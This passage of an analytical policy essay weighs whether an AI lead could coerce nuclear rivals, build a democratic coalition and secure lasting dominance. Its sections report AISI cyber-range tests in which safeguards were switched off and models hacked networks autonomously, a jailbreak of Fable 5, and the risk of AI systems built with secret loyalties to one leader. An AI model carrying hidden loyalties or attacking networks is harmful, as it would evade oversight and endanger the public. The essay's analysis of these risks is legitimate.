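Real failures would be correlated, since one mistaken assumption about decoys could let dozens of launchers survive. The attacker also could not measure its chances with a realistic test, as Fearon and Winter-Levy both stress, so a president would have to trust a prediction about something nobody had ever done.

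Some strategists think an attack can be useful without destroying every enemy weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing argument between those who think even a few surviving weapons make victory meaningless and those who see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The second view has long influenced American policy. Like Kroenig's view, it makes nuclear superiority more valuable, but a president acting on it would still have to accept the possible loss of two cities to win a concession.

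Submarine tracking is likely to improve because AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but public evidence does not suggest that anyone is close to finding every submarine at once. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The United States tracked many Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow straits, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Chinese submarines can stay near home, where China can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors.

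China and Russia carry some missiles on large trucks, known as mobile launchers. AI may help most in finding these, because the United States probably collects far more images than its analysts can examine. But China can protect the launchers cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys and driving the trucks faster, none of which requires AI as good as America's.

**Operators.** A state with an AI lead would have to influence enough of the people who run a rival's nuclear weapons, at the right time, without anyone noticing. Fearon says he does not know what could be done if AI could brainwash officers or leaders. He considers that power fanciful, and thinks that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five worst problems. Amodei has said only that such influence operations are possible. This route is the hardest to rule out because there is so little evidence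 to examine.

**Warning and command systems.** Blinding a country's satellites could delay its response but would not destroy any missiles. Governments also prepare for the loss of their communications. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, mainly by buying time for strikes on the weapons. Attempting one would also be dangerous, because a country that detected the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun.

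Attackers have the advantage over missile defences because decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could try to smuggle bombs into an enemy's territory.

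### The case that cheap engineering changes the balance

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a rival has mostly been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack. If a rival believed all this, the leading country would gain leverage over it without attacking.

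Pimpale's argument depends on how far the cost of interceptors falls. In his example, an attacker's missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so defence loses. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, which would make defence cheaper than attack. That is a hundredfold fall, but he predicts only a tenfold one, which would make the two weapons cost the same.

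His evidence for the tenfold cut comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend about 50 to 70% of their money on research and administration, the work AI could most easily take over. If AI did all of it for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of producing and launching the rockets to fall by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects savings there too, because components contain a lot of engineering labour and military suppliers have extra paperwork, but he does not show that the savings would be that large.

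The rival must also fail to get the same savings. If China's AI were only months behind, its missiles and decoys would become cheaper soon after America's interceptors did. Pimpale acknowledges that a country that saw the satellites going up could expand its arsenal or attack the AI projects behind them.

In the scenario that worries Winter-Levy and Lalwani most, speed matters more than cost. If AI improved from human level to far beyond it within weeks or months, the resulting military advantage could leave a nuclear-armed state without its protection before it had time to adapt. They think governments should take this possibility seriously, although armies would still need time to test and adopt whatever the AI invented. Better analysis of existing satellite images would be especially hard for a rival to notice.

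That secrecy helps with a surprise attack but not with compellence, because China cannot give in to a threat it does not know about. If the coalition proved that it could find Chinese submarines, Beijing would move them, change how they operated and build more of its other weapons. Similarly, China could learn what to repair from a convincing demonstration of hacking. The coalition could therefore use a hidden breakthrough as leverage only if its advantage lasted after China learned of it.

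### What the hacking tests of 2026 measured

AI's hacking ability has improved faster than most of the capabilities above. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

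AISI published a much stronger result on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, without human help. The models had to gain control of the research section of a fictional company. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and had not deliberately planted a way in. The two models devised experiments, built their own tools and developed new techniques. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a typical cost of $168 and a time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

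The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion.
- One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates.
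- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other test conditions may have lowered the models' results, and the institute noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. The security firm Irregular ran a separate test on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

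These results are good evidence that AI can now break into reasonably well-protected networks at very low cost, but they are little evidence about whether it could disarm a nuclear state. The models had to take over only one section of one network, and a failed run cost a few hundred dollars. An attacker trying to disarm China would have to block every way of ordering a launch at the same moment, and keep them all blocked for long enough to destroy the weapons. Parts of the command systems have no connection to the internet, and the attacker would have to succeed without practising on them, when a single failure could kill millions of people.

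The tests are more relevant to lesser coercion, such as the coalition threatening to disrupt China's power grid, banks or factories. That threat is plausible, but Chinese models were only months behind in hacking, so Beijing could threaten similar damage in return. Winter-Levy also calls the record of cyberattacks and economic sanctions against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

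### How much of a lead would be enough

Few of the people in this debate give a number of months. Their arguments imply the following minimums for coercing a nuclear power on something it considers vital:

| Source | Capability needed | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence that can disable or destroy a nuclear deterrent | Probably a couple of years, or months if AI improves itself very quickly |
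| Amodei | Predominance in powerful AI, which might defeat the deterrent or work around it | No stated minimum |
| Pimpale | Cheap satellites, drones and interceptors on a huge scale | Long enough to build them before the rival can respond |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Near-certainty of stopping every form of retaliation at once | AI progress that stays ahead of the rival's ability to adapt |
| Fearon | A reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, which he considers very unlikely | Being first to AGI would not be enough |

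*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, takes a position between Pimpale's and Fearon's. It argues that nuclear weapons only give a state more time, and that without a comparable AI base the state will eventually lose its power. China has a large AI industry, so on this view it could use that time to protect its forces.

A lead of several months, like America's in 2026, would be enough to coerce a nuclear-armed state only in Aschenbrenner's fastest scenario. It might still help the coalition obtain smaller concessions, such as limited inspections or a shared rule against fully automated AI research. Beijing would lose much less by making these concessions than by giving up the competition, and it could withdraw them if the coalition broke its word.

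## Would other countries join in exchange for access to AI?

Amodei's plan to isolate Beijing relies on other countries supporting the coalition in return for AI's benefits, because small concessions from Beijing would not isolate it. The plan requires that the offer be good enough to change what governments do, and that those governments be willing to depend on whoever makes it.

### What the coalition could give and take back

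The coalition has four main things to offer, and it could withdraw some of them much more easily than others.

| Offer | How the coalition could withdraw it | What the member would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Switch it off within hours | The work the model has already done |
| Advanced chips | Refuse to sell spare parts and newer generations | The chips, which still work but fall behind |
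| New medicines | Stop supplying them or sharing approvals | Drugs in stock, and perhaps the ability to copy them |
| Joint defence | End its guarantees, shared intelligence and software updates | Weapons it has already received |

Amodei writes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, so patients in a country that shared approvals with the coalition might get treatments much sooner. But threatening to withhold medicines would be a poor tactic, because denying cures to sick people would lose the coalition much of the goodwill it was trying to win.

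In return, members would help keep chips and chip-making tools from adversaries. In his 2026 version, Amodei also asks for common safety rules and safeguards against repression. For a few countries, restricting exports is expensive. The Dutch company ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, so it loses business whenever the Dutch government tightens export controls. Most countries sell no such equipment and would lose much less, but their support would also do less to slow China.

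### Atoms for Peace

Amodei's precedent for offering other countries access to AI is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower could also threaten force, with an American nuclear stockpile that grew from about 1,200 warheads that year to more than 18,000 in 1960.

The United States gave dozens of countries research reactors, enriched uranium fuel and training. Recipients promised to use them peacefully, and most accepted inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency gradually took over after its founding in 1957. Some early deals relied on promises alone. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but no inspectors checked. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from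 CIRUS and described the explosion as peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 for his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012). He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Even ordinary help, such as research reactors and training, raised the risk, though most recipients never sought a bomb. In 2017 Nicholas Miller disputed the link. He found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to obtain weapons, partly because foreign governments watched them closely and sanctions could hurt them more. Miller's explanation helps Amodei's argument because it suggests that a country dependent on foreign technology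 has a reason to keep to its supplier's terms.

But dependence did not make recipients loyal. India accepted help from both the United States and the Soviet Union. Iran received a reactor from the United States in 1967 and became its enemy in 1979. Washington stopped supplying fuel for the reactor, and Argentina later provided some. In 2010, Iran said it was enriching uranium to nearly 20% to fuel the reactor.

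The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a more encouraging precedent for offering countries technology in exchange for cooperation. It combined access to civilian nuclear technology with much fuller inspections, and nearly every country joined. But most of them gave up only a weapon they didn't have and weren't trying to build. Taking sides against China, the largest trading partner of many countries, would be a bigger sacrifice.

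A supplier can cut off access to a model that runs in an American data centre, much as it can stop supplying fuel for a reactor. It can also monitor how people use the model. Anthropic, for example, requires customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. No nuclear inspector had such a continuous view. This makes a hosted model safer to share than a reactor, but a foreign ministry using one would leave its records with an American company. The supplier has less control over chips and copied model weights, which are more like the reactor itself.

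### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

Amodei offers rivals the same bargain as everyone else, and the United States tried something similar with the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

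The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the bomb first and set up controls afterwards. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors to its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had their weapons and expertise. The Soviets also expected countries friendly to the United States to hold a majority in the new authority. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini in the Pacific.

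Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The outcome is a discouraging precedent for the last step of Amodei's argument, in which isolated rivals give up. The Soviet Union was almost alone on the commission but kept developing its bomb.

### The coalition Washington has built

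American officials have mostly treated AI as a product to export, which is the approach Amodei criticises. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans and diplomacy. The order does not require the buyers to be democracies.

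The closest thing to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including India, Germany, Italy, the Philippines, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, takes part only as an observer.

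In the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also agree to reduce excessive dependencies and cooperate to protect sensitive technology. They do not promise to defend one another, and the declaration does not mention democracy, elections or human rights.

The group's main statement on domestic policy is a separate declaration that nearly three dozen countries signed in June 2026. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, a different direction from Amodei's shared safety rules.

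Ten governments went a little further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies, such as chip-making know-how, and infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and data networks. They also planned five working groups. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days.

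In March the State Department announced that it intended to put a modest $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Dividing the full sum equally among the 24 signatories other than the United States would give each about $10 million.

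Members may care more about chips. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* predicted that members would benefit from advanced chips and some relief from export controls. Singapore's experience suggests that membership doesn't guarantee that relief. It was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the American chip rule that took effect four days later requires sellers to get licences for sales there because of the smuggling risk.

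The Philippines shows what a member may have to give. Its government agreed to host a Pax Silica industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell cites official estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, and reports that tens of thousands of people have protested. A Philippine official said in May that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. The American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, denied seeking immunity. The dispute was an early test of Amodei's promise that members would keep full authority over their own affairs.

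The agreements that have restricted China most are older and narrower. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of advanced chip-making tools after long American pressure. Neither country needed the promise of powerful AI to do this, so the agreements are weak evidence that offering access to AI would persuade other countries to join.

### Gulf monarchies in a democratic coalition

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, five months before the European Union. Both are monarchies with cheap energy and large investment funds, and their people cannot vote their rulers out. Amodei wanted to start with democracies, but Washington admitted these two early without asking them to change how they govern. In November 2025, the Commerce Department had also allowed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each.

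The Gulf states' membership supports one part of Amodei's argument, that governments that do not share American values will sign up when the terms suit them and may accept some limits. The UAE has signed a declaration that seeks to combat unauthorised transfers of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). But their membership weakens the claim that a larger coalition means a more democratic world. In January 2026 Amodei ranked non-democracies with large datacentres among his main worries, and American policy is helping some non-democracies acquire them.

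Amodei has faced this problem himself. In a message to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, he conceded that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but he still opposed building large training clusters there. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. Accepting Gulf investment is safer than providing datacentres to the region, because an investor without control cannot seize the models. The US government has been willing to do both.

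### The cut-off of June 2026

America's allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a few weeks in 2026, after a US government order on 12 June made Anthropic take the models offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

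The concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* traces the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, whose researchers had found one in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

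The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions.

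The interruption was short, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The US government may also have been sincerely worried about hacking. Even so, its order made no exception for allies.

### What Europeans concluded

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), a statement by the liberals in the European Parliament, condemned the decision and called for faster investment in European computing. Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that leaders across the continent wanted Europe to build its own frontier models.

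This wish predates the cut-off. DigiconAsia notes that the European Commission had published its Tech Sovereignty Package nine days earlier. The package includes a new chips law, an open-source strategy and a four-level scale for rating how independent a cloud or AI service is. The German Marshall Fund observes that Europeans first discussed such measures as protection against Chinese technology and are now aiming them at American technology.

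Europe would struggle to become independent quickly. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), estimates that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Negele and colleagues warn that Europe may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming marginal. They want the European Commission's president to order a full study of how Europe can benefit from AGI and stay sovereign.

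ASML gives Europe bargaining power, although Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens it. The Commission joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining as a source of new opportunities for European business. So Europe joined while preparing to depend less on America, and most careful governments will probably do the same.

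Withdrawing help from a partner can push it to develop the technology itself. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb in 1957, refused to deliver it in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year. The Chinese named their own project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in 1964. If Europeans reacted to American pressure by building their own frontier models, the coalition would contain another competitor, which would add to the pressure to cut corners on safety.

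### The free alternative

Governments can also download Chinese open-weight models. Once a country has a copy on its own servers, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. The country does not have to send its data abroad or join China's new AI organisation. Kazakhstan belongs to both that organisation and Pax Silica.

The models may reflect Chinese censorship or contain hidden weaknesses, and their developers may stop publishing new ones. They also need good chips, most of which are American. A country that wants to be independent would still be short of computing power, so chips are a stronger source of leverage than models.

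American companies could publish open models too, as OpenAI did in August 2025. Because nobody could take those models back, recipients could trust them more, but the coalition could no longer use them to reward or punish anyone.

### Could the benefits outweigh the distrust?

Amodei expects less aligned countries to accept the coalition's standards "in exchange for the enormous benefits of membership". A supporter can add that governments already depend on America in important ways. Europeans relied on GPS, the American satellite navigation system, for years even though Washington could degrade the signal. But they also spent billions of euros on their own system, Galileo.

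A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Let b be what a country gains each year by using the best American AI instead of the best alternative. Let C be the cost of suddenly losing access, and q the chance of that happening in a given year. Relying on American AI pays if

(1 − q) × b > q × C.

The highest risk worth accepting is therefore b/(b + C). What matters is b, the advantage over the alternative, and not the total benefit of AI. Suppose AI produces growth of 20% a year, as in Amodei's dream scenario, and a country using the alternative is always a fixed time behind. If a sudden cut-off would cost 30% of a year's income, the results are:

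| How far the alternative is behind | Income lost by using it | Highest yearly risk of a cut-off worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6% | 16% |
| 9 months | 13% | 30% |
| 3 years | 42% | 58% |

Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models averaged four months in 2026. With a gap that small, even enormous benefits are a weak reason to join the coalition, because a country outside it could get most of them a few months later through open models. The offer of AI's benefits therefore depends on the same lead as the coalition's military superiority. Tighter chip controls would strengthen both, while leaks of American research would weaken them.

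The table probably makes the alternative look better than it is, because it assumes that an outsider has enough chips. It may also understate the harm from a cut-off, which would grow as hospitals and power grids became dependent on one supplier. The coalition could reduce that harm by guaranteeing notice. If six months' warning halved the damage, a country facing a four-month gap could accept a 28% yearly risk of a cut-off. Amodei's plan contains no such guarantee, and the order of June 2026 took effect the day it was issued.

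A non-binding declaration commits a government to little, so signatures are weak evidence that countries would join in exchange for access to AI. It would be better evidence if governments ran essential services on closed American models under long contracts when they could have used open ones. It would also help Amodei's case if the Netherlands or South Korea gave up more sales to China without an American threat, or if countries such as Kazakhstan left the Chinese organisation. The hardest test of the 2026 version is whether a Gulf monarchy would let an outside body check how it uses AI on its own people, and by December no one had asked a Gulf monarchy to allow this.

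## Would democratic superiority last and stay democratic?

Amodei hopes that if the coalition won enough members and gained military superiority, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". In 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and the Soviet Union broke up. The United States no longer had a rival of comparable strength, and formerly communist countries were holding free elections.

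### What Fukuyama argued

Francis Fukuyama published his essay "The End of History?" in 1989, while the Soviet Union still existed. According to Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), he argued that countries would either converge on liberal democratic capitalism or drift into dysfunction. In an August 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he explained that by "end" he meant the direction in which history is heading, not an end to events, and by "history" something close to modernisation.

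Fukuyama's reasoning starts from the desire for recognition. People want others to treat them as equals, and they will give up money or even risk their lives for it. Communist governments provided jobs and health care, but a small elite made every important decision and nobody could complain. Liberal democracy gives all citizens rights and a share in governing, so he thought no other system could satisfy them better. Twenty-five years later he still believed liberal democracy had no real competitors, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Fukuyama reflects on 'End of History'*.

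Amodei's strategy aims to give democracies the most power, whereas Fukuyama's thesis is about which ideas people accept. If people everywhere want democracy for Fukuyama's reasons, democracies should be able to prevail without permanent military superiority. A permanently dominant bloc would also deny other nations the equal standing that Fukuyama thinks people want.

Amodei could reply that Fukuyama's argument holds only while rulers need the people they rule. A dictator with obedient machines could ignore the demand for recognition as long as the machines worked. Democracies might then need superior power just to give people elsewhere a chance of getting the government they want.

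### How a temporary lead might become permanent

Amodei suggests that self-improving AI could extend the democracies' lead, and that uncensored information and rising living standards could make more countries democratic. He is tentative about all of this and writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

If China follows the same path as the coalition, recursive self-improvement increases the advantage the coalition gets from each month of its lead, but doesn't make the lead longer. A coalition that was ten months ahead would reach the limit of AI capability ten months before China. To make its dominance permanent, it would have to use that time to stop China from catching up, by cutting off more chips, by sabotage or by force. Self-improvement could make such action more effective, but the coalition would still have to decide to take it.

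The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested part of the second idea in a field experiment in Beijing. They gave university students free tools to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they reported that access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. When they also gave students a temporary incentive to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards, and their political beliefs changed substantially. So Amodei is probably right that free information can weaken support for an autocracy, but people have to want it first. An AI assistant might arouse their curiosity better than a news website, if the government failed to block it.

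Amodei's third idea relies on a historical link between development and democracy that he calls "very loose". In *Modernization* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that wealth did little to turn dictatorships into democracies, but made existing democracies much more likely to survive. If that pattern continued, AI-driven growth would do more to keep the coalition's members democratic than to make China democratic.

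In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama argues that AI cannot build a new society by itself. He considers explosive growth unlikely because intelligence is only one of the many things an economy needs. He also expects people to delegate too much authority to machines, the subject of *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*. He told Mounk that society already depends too much on a few giant technology companies.

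An older argument of Fukuyama's is a bigger problem for an eternal 1991. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), his book on biotechnology, he wrote that history could not end unless science did, because new technology might change human nature and the politics based on it. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker later interviewed him about whether AGI could restart history. Amodei expects AI to bring the fastest scientific progress ever, so by Fukuyama's reasoning any political settlement is unlikely to last.

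### What theories of unipolarity predict

Political scientists have argued since 1990 about how long one state can dominate the world. The columnist Charles Krauthammer began the debate with his essay "The Unipolar Moment". He thought other countries might match the United States in about a generation. In 2002 he wrote that America's advantage had grown and would last as long as Americans chose to maintain it.

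William Wohlforth gave a more systematic defence in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the United States led in economic, military and technological power all at once, so other states had little reason to start a rivalry they could not win. America's potential rivals were also one another's neighbours, so any that grew too strong would alarm the others long before it could challenge Washington.

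Christopher Layne disagreed in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993). He studied French dominance in the seventeenth century and British dominance in the nineteenth, and concluded that other states respond by building up their own power, which scholars call balancing. He predicted that new great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), considered unipolarity the least durable arrangement. He argued that a dominant state tends to exhaust itself on foreign projects, and that even if it behaves well, other states cannot be sure it will continue to. Waltz expected them to balance eventually but said his theory could not predict when.

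Layne's date was too early, though China has since become far stronger. By 2012 he thought American dominance was ending. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks still denied in 2023 that the world had become bipolar or multipolar. So scholars don't agree on how long American dominance lasted after 1991.

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro questioned whether a world with one great power would be peaceful. He noted that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. He argued that small states that defy the dominant power have no other great power to protect them, so they may seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant power may attack to stop them.

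| | Prediction for an AI-based lead | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer | It lasts as long as the coalition's voters are willing to maintain it | Machines could fight with fewer human losses, so voters might tire of it more slowly |
| Wohlforth | It is stable only if the coalition is also far ahead in wealth and military power | Self-improving AI could widen all the gaps, but distance protects nobody from hacking |
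| Layne and Waltz | Rivals build or copy AI and help one another | Copying makes balancing faster, while better surveillance could help the coalition block it |
| Monteiro | The coalition fights repeated wars against small, defiant states | Cheap drones could make those wars more tempting |

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro added that dominance could last a long time if nuclear weapons make the other major powers feel secure and the dominant state lets their economies grow. The entente strategy threatens both conditions. Chip controls hold back an industry that Amodei expects to be the main source of national power. If AI also endangered China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, Beijing could no longer safely accept second place. On Monteiro's theory, the coalition would probably keep its lead longer if it let China's economy grow and didn't threaten its nuclear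 deterrent.

### What "eternal" adds

An advantage that lasts decades is much easier to imagine than one that lasts forever. If the coalition has the same chance of losing its advantage every year, its prospects look like this:

| Yearly chance of losing it | Chance of lasting 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | Almost zero |
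| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

The coalition also has to stay democratic. If each year it has a 1% chance of losing its military superiority and a separate 1% chance of losing its democracy, the chance of keeping both for a century is about 13%. Losing only democracy would be worse than losing both, because a dictatorship would then inherit weapons that nobody else could resist.

Even a successful coalition might regret making its position permanent. In April 1991 women in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden took part in its assembly for the first time, after a court forced the men to admit them. No country yet allowed same-sex marriage, and Fukuyama cites the demand for it as an example of the desire for recognition. Amodei wants to preserve the democracies' power, not their laws, and he hopes AI will make these countries fairer. But rivals can also push a democracy to improve. In 1952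 the American government told the Supreme Court that racial segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad and helping communist propaganda. The historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) how often this concern influenced Washington, though she also describes how the Cold War narrowed the range of acceptable dissent.

Arena Magazine says the future in Amodei's essay might secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". People outside those democracies could not vote for the governments that held this power. Amodei's hope that the whole world will eventually join the coalition answers part of this objection, but only if new members gain a real share in its decisions.

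### Weapons that need few people

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Officers later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out, but they held back, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within about three hours. If Yoon had commanded obedient drones, his attempt might have succeeded. South Korea is an established democracy and makes much of the memory that AI chips need, so any coalition would want it as a member.

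The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will stop it. If each participant had an independent 1% chance of refusing and stopping the plot, one that needed 1,000 people would almost certainly fail, while one that needed ten would have a 90% chance of succeeding. Real participants influence one another, and many join whichever side seems to be winning, so large coups do sometimes succeed. But a leader who needs only a handful of people can choose them for loyalty.

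In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three things that would make this danger worse. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be loyal to one leader rather than to the law. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems, which could then pass those loyalties on to the successors they design. A few people might also have exclusive access to the best AI for weapons, strategy or hacking. The plotters could be heads of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company.

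In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how human-level AI could also break democratic institutions by severely concentrating the world economy. He considers this an extreme case, not the most likely outcome.

The entente strategy could contribute to all three of Davidson and colleagues' risk factors because it needs large numbers of AI-powered weapons, close ties between companies and the armed forces, and tight secrecy to protect the lead. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful AI so that they can check one another. The coalition could do this at home while still denying the models to China, but each additional group with access gives foreign spies another target.

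### The limits Amodei proposes

In January 2026, Amodei listed democracies among the dangers. His main fear was that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He noted that some democracies were already losing the safeguards that keep their armed forces and spies from acting against citizens. His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He therefore rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely, but permits autonomous weapons and AI strategists under strict oversight.

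In June Amodei warned of a "surprise seizure of power" and explained how the safeguards he wants from coalition members might work. A court or legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Developers could also train the weapons' AI to seek out and obey legitimate authority, including judges and legislators. His proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home would ideally cover the police as well as the army.

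A guest on Mounk's podcast described the legal gap that Amodei's ban on bulk purchases of personal data would close. American agencies can often buy private information from commercial vendors, and the relevant national security laws do not count analysing it as surveillance. Agencies once needed skilled analysts to learn much from such data, but AI can cheaply analyse data on millions of people.

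LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a law that would involve Congress more directly. It would ban certain sensitive uses of AI by default, and Congress would vote on individual exceptions. Each request would name the system, its authorised users and its safeguards. This would make secret or sudden deployment harder, though Congress might approve too many uses in a crisis or too few in a war.

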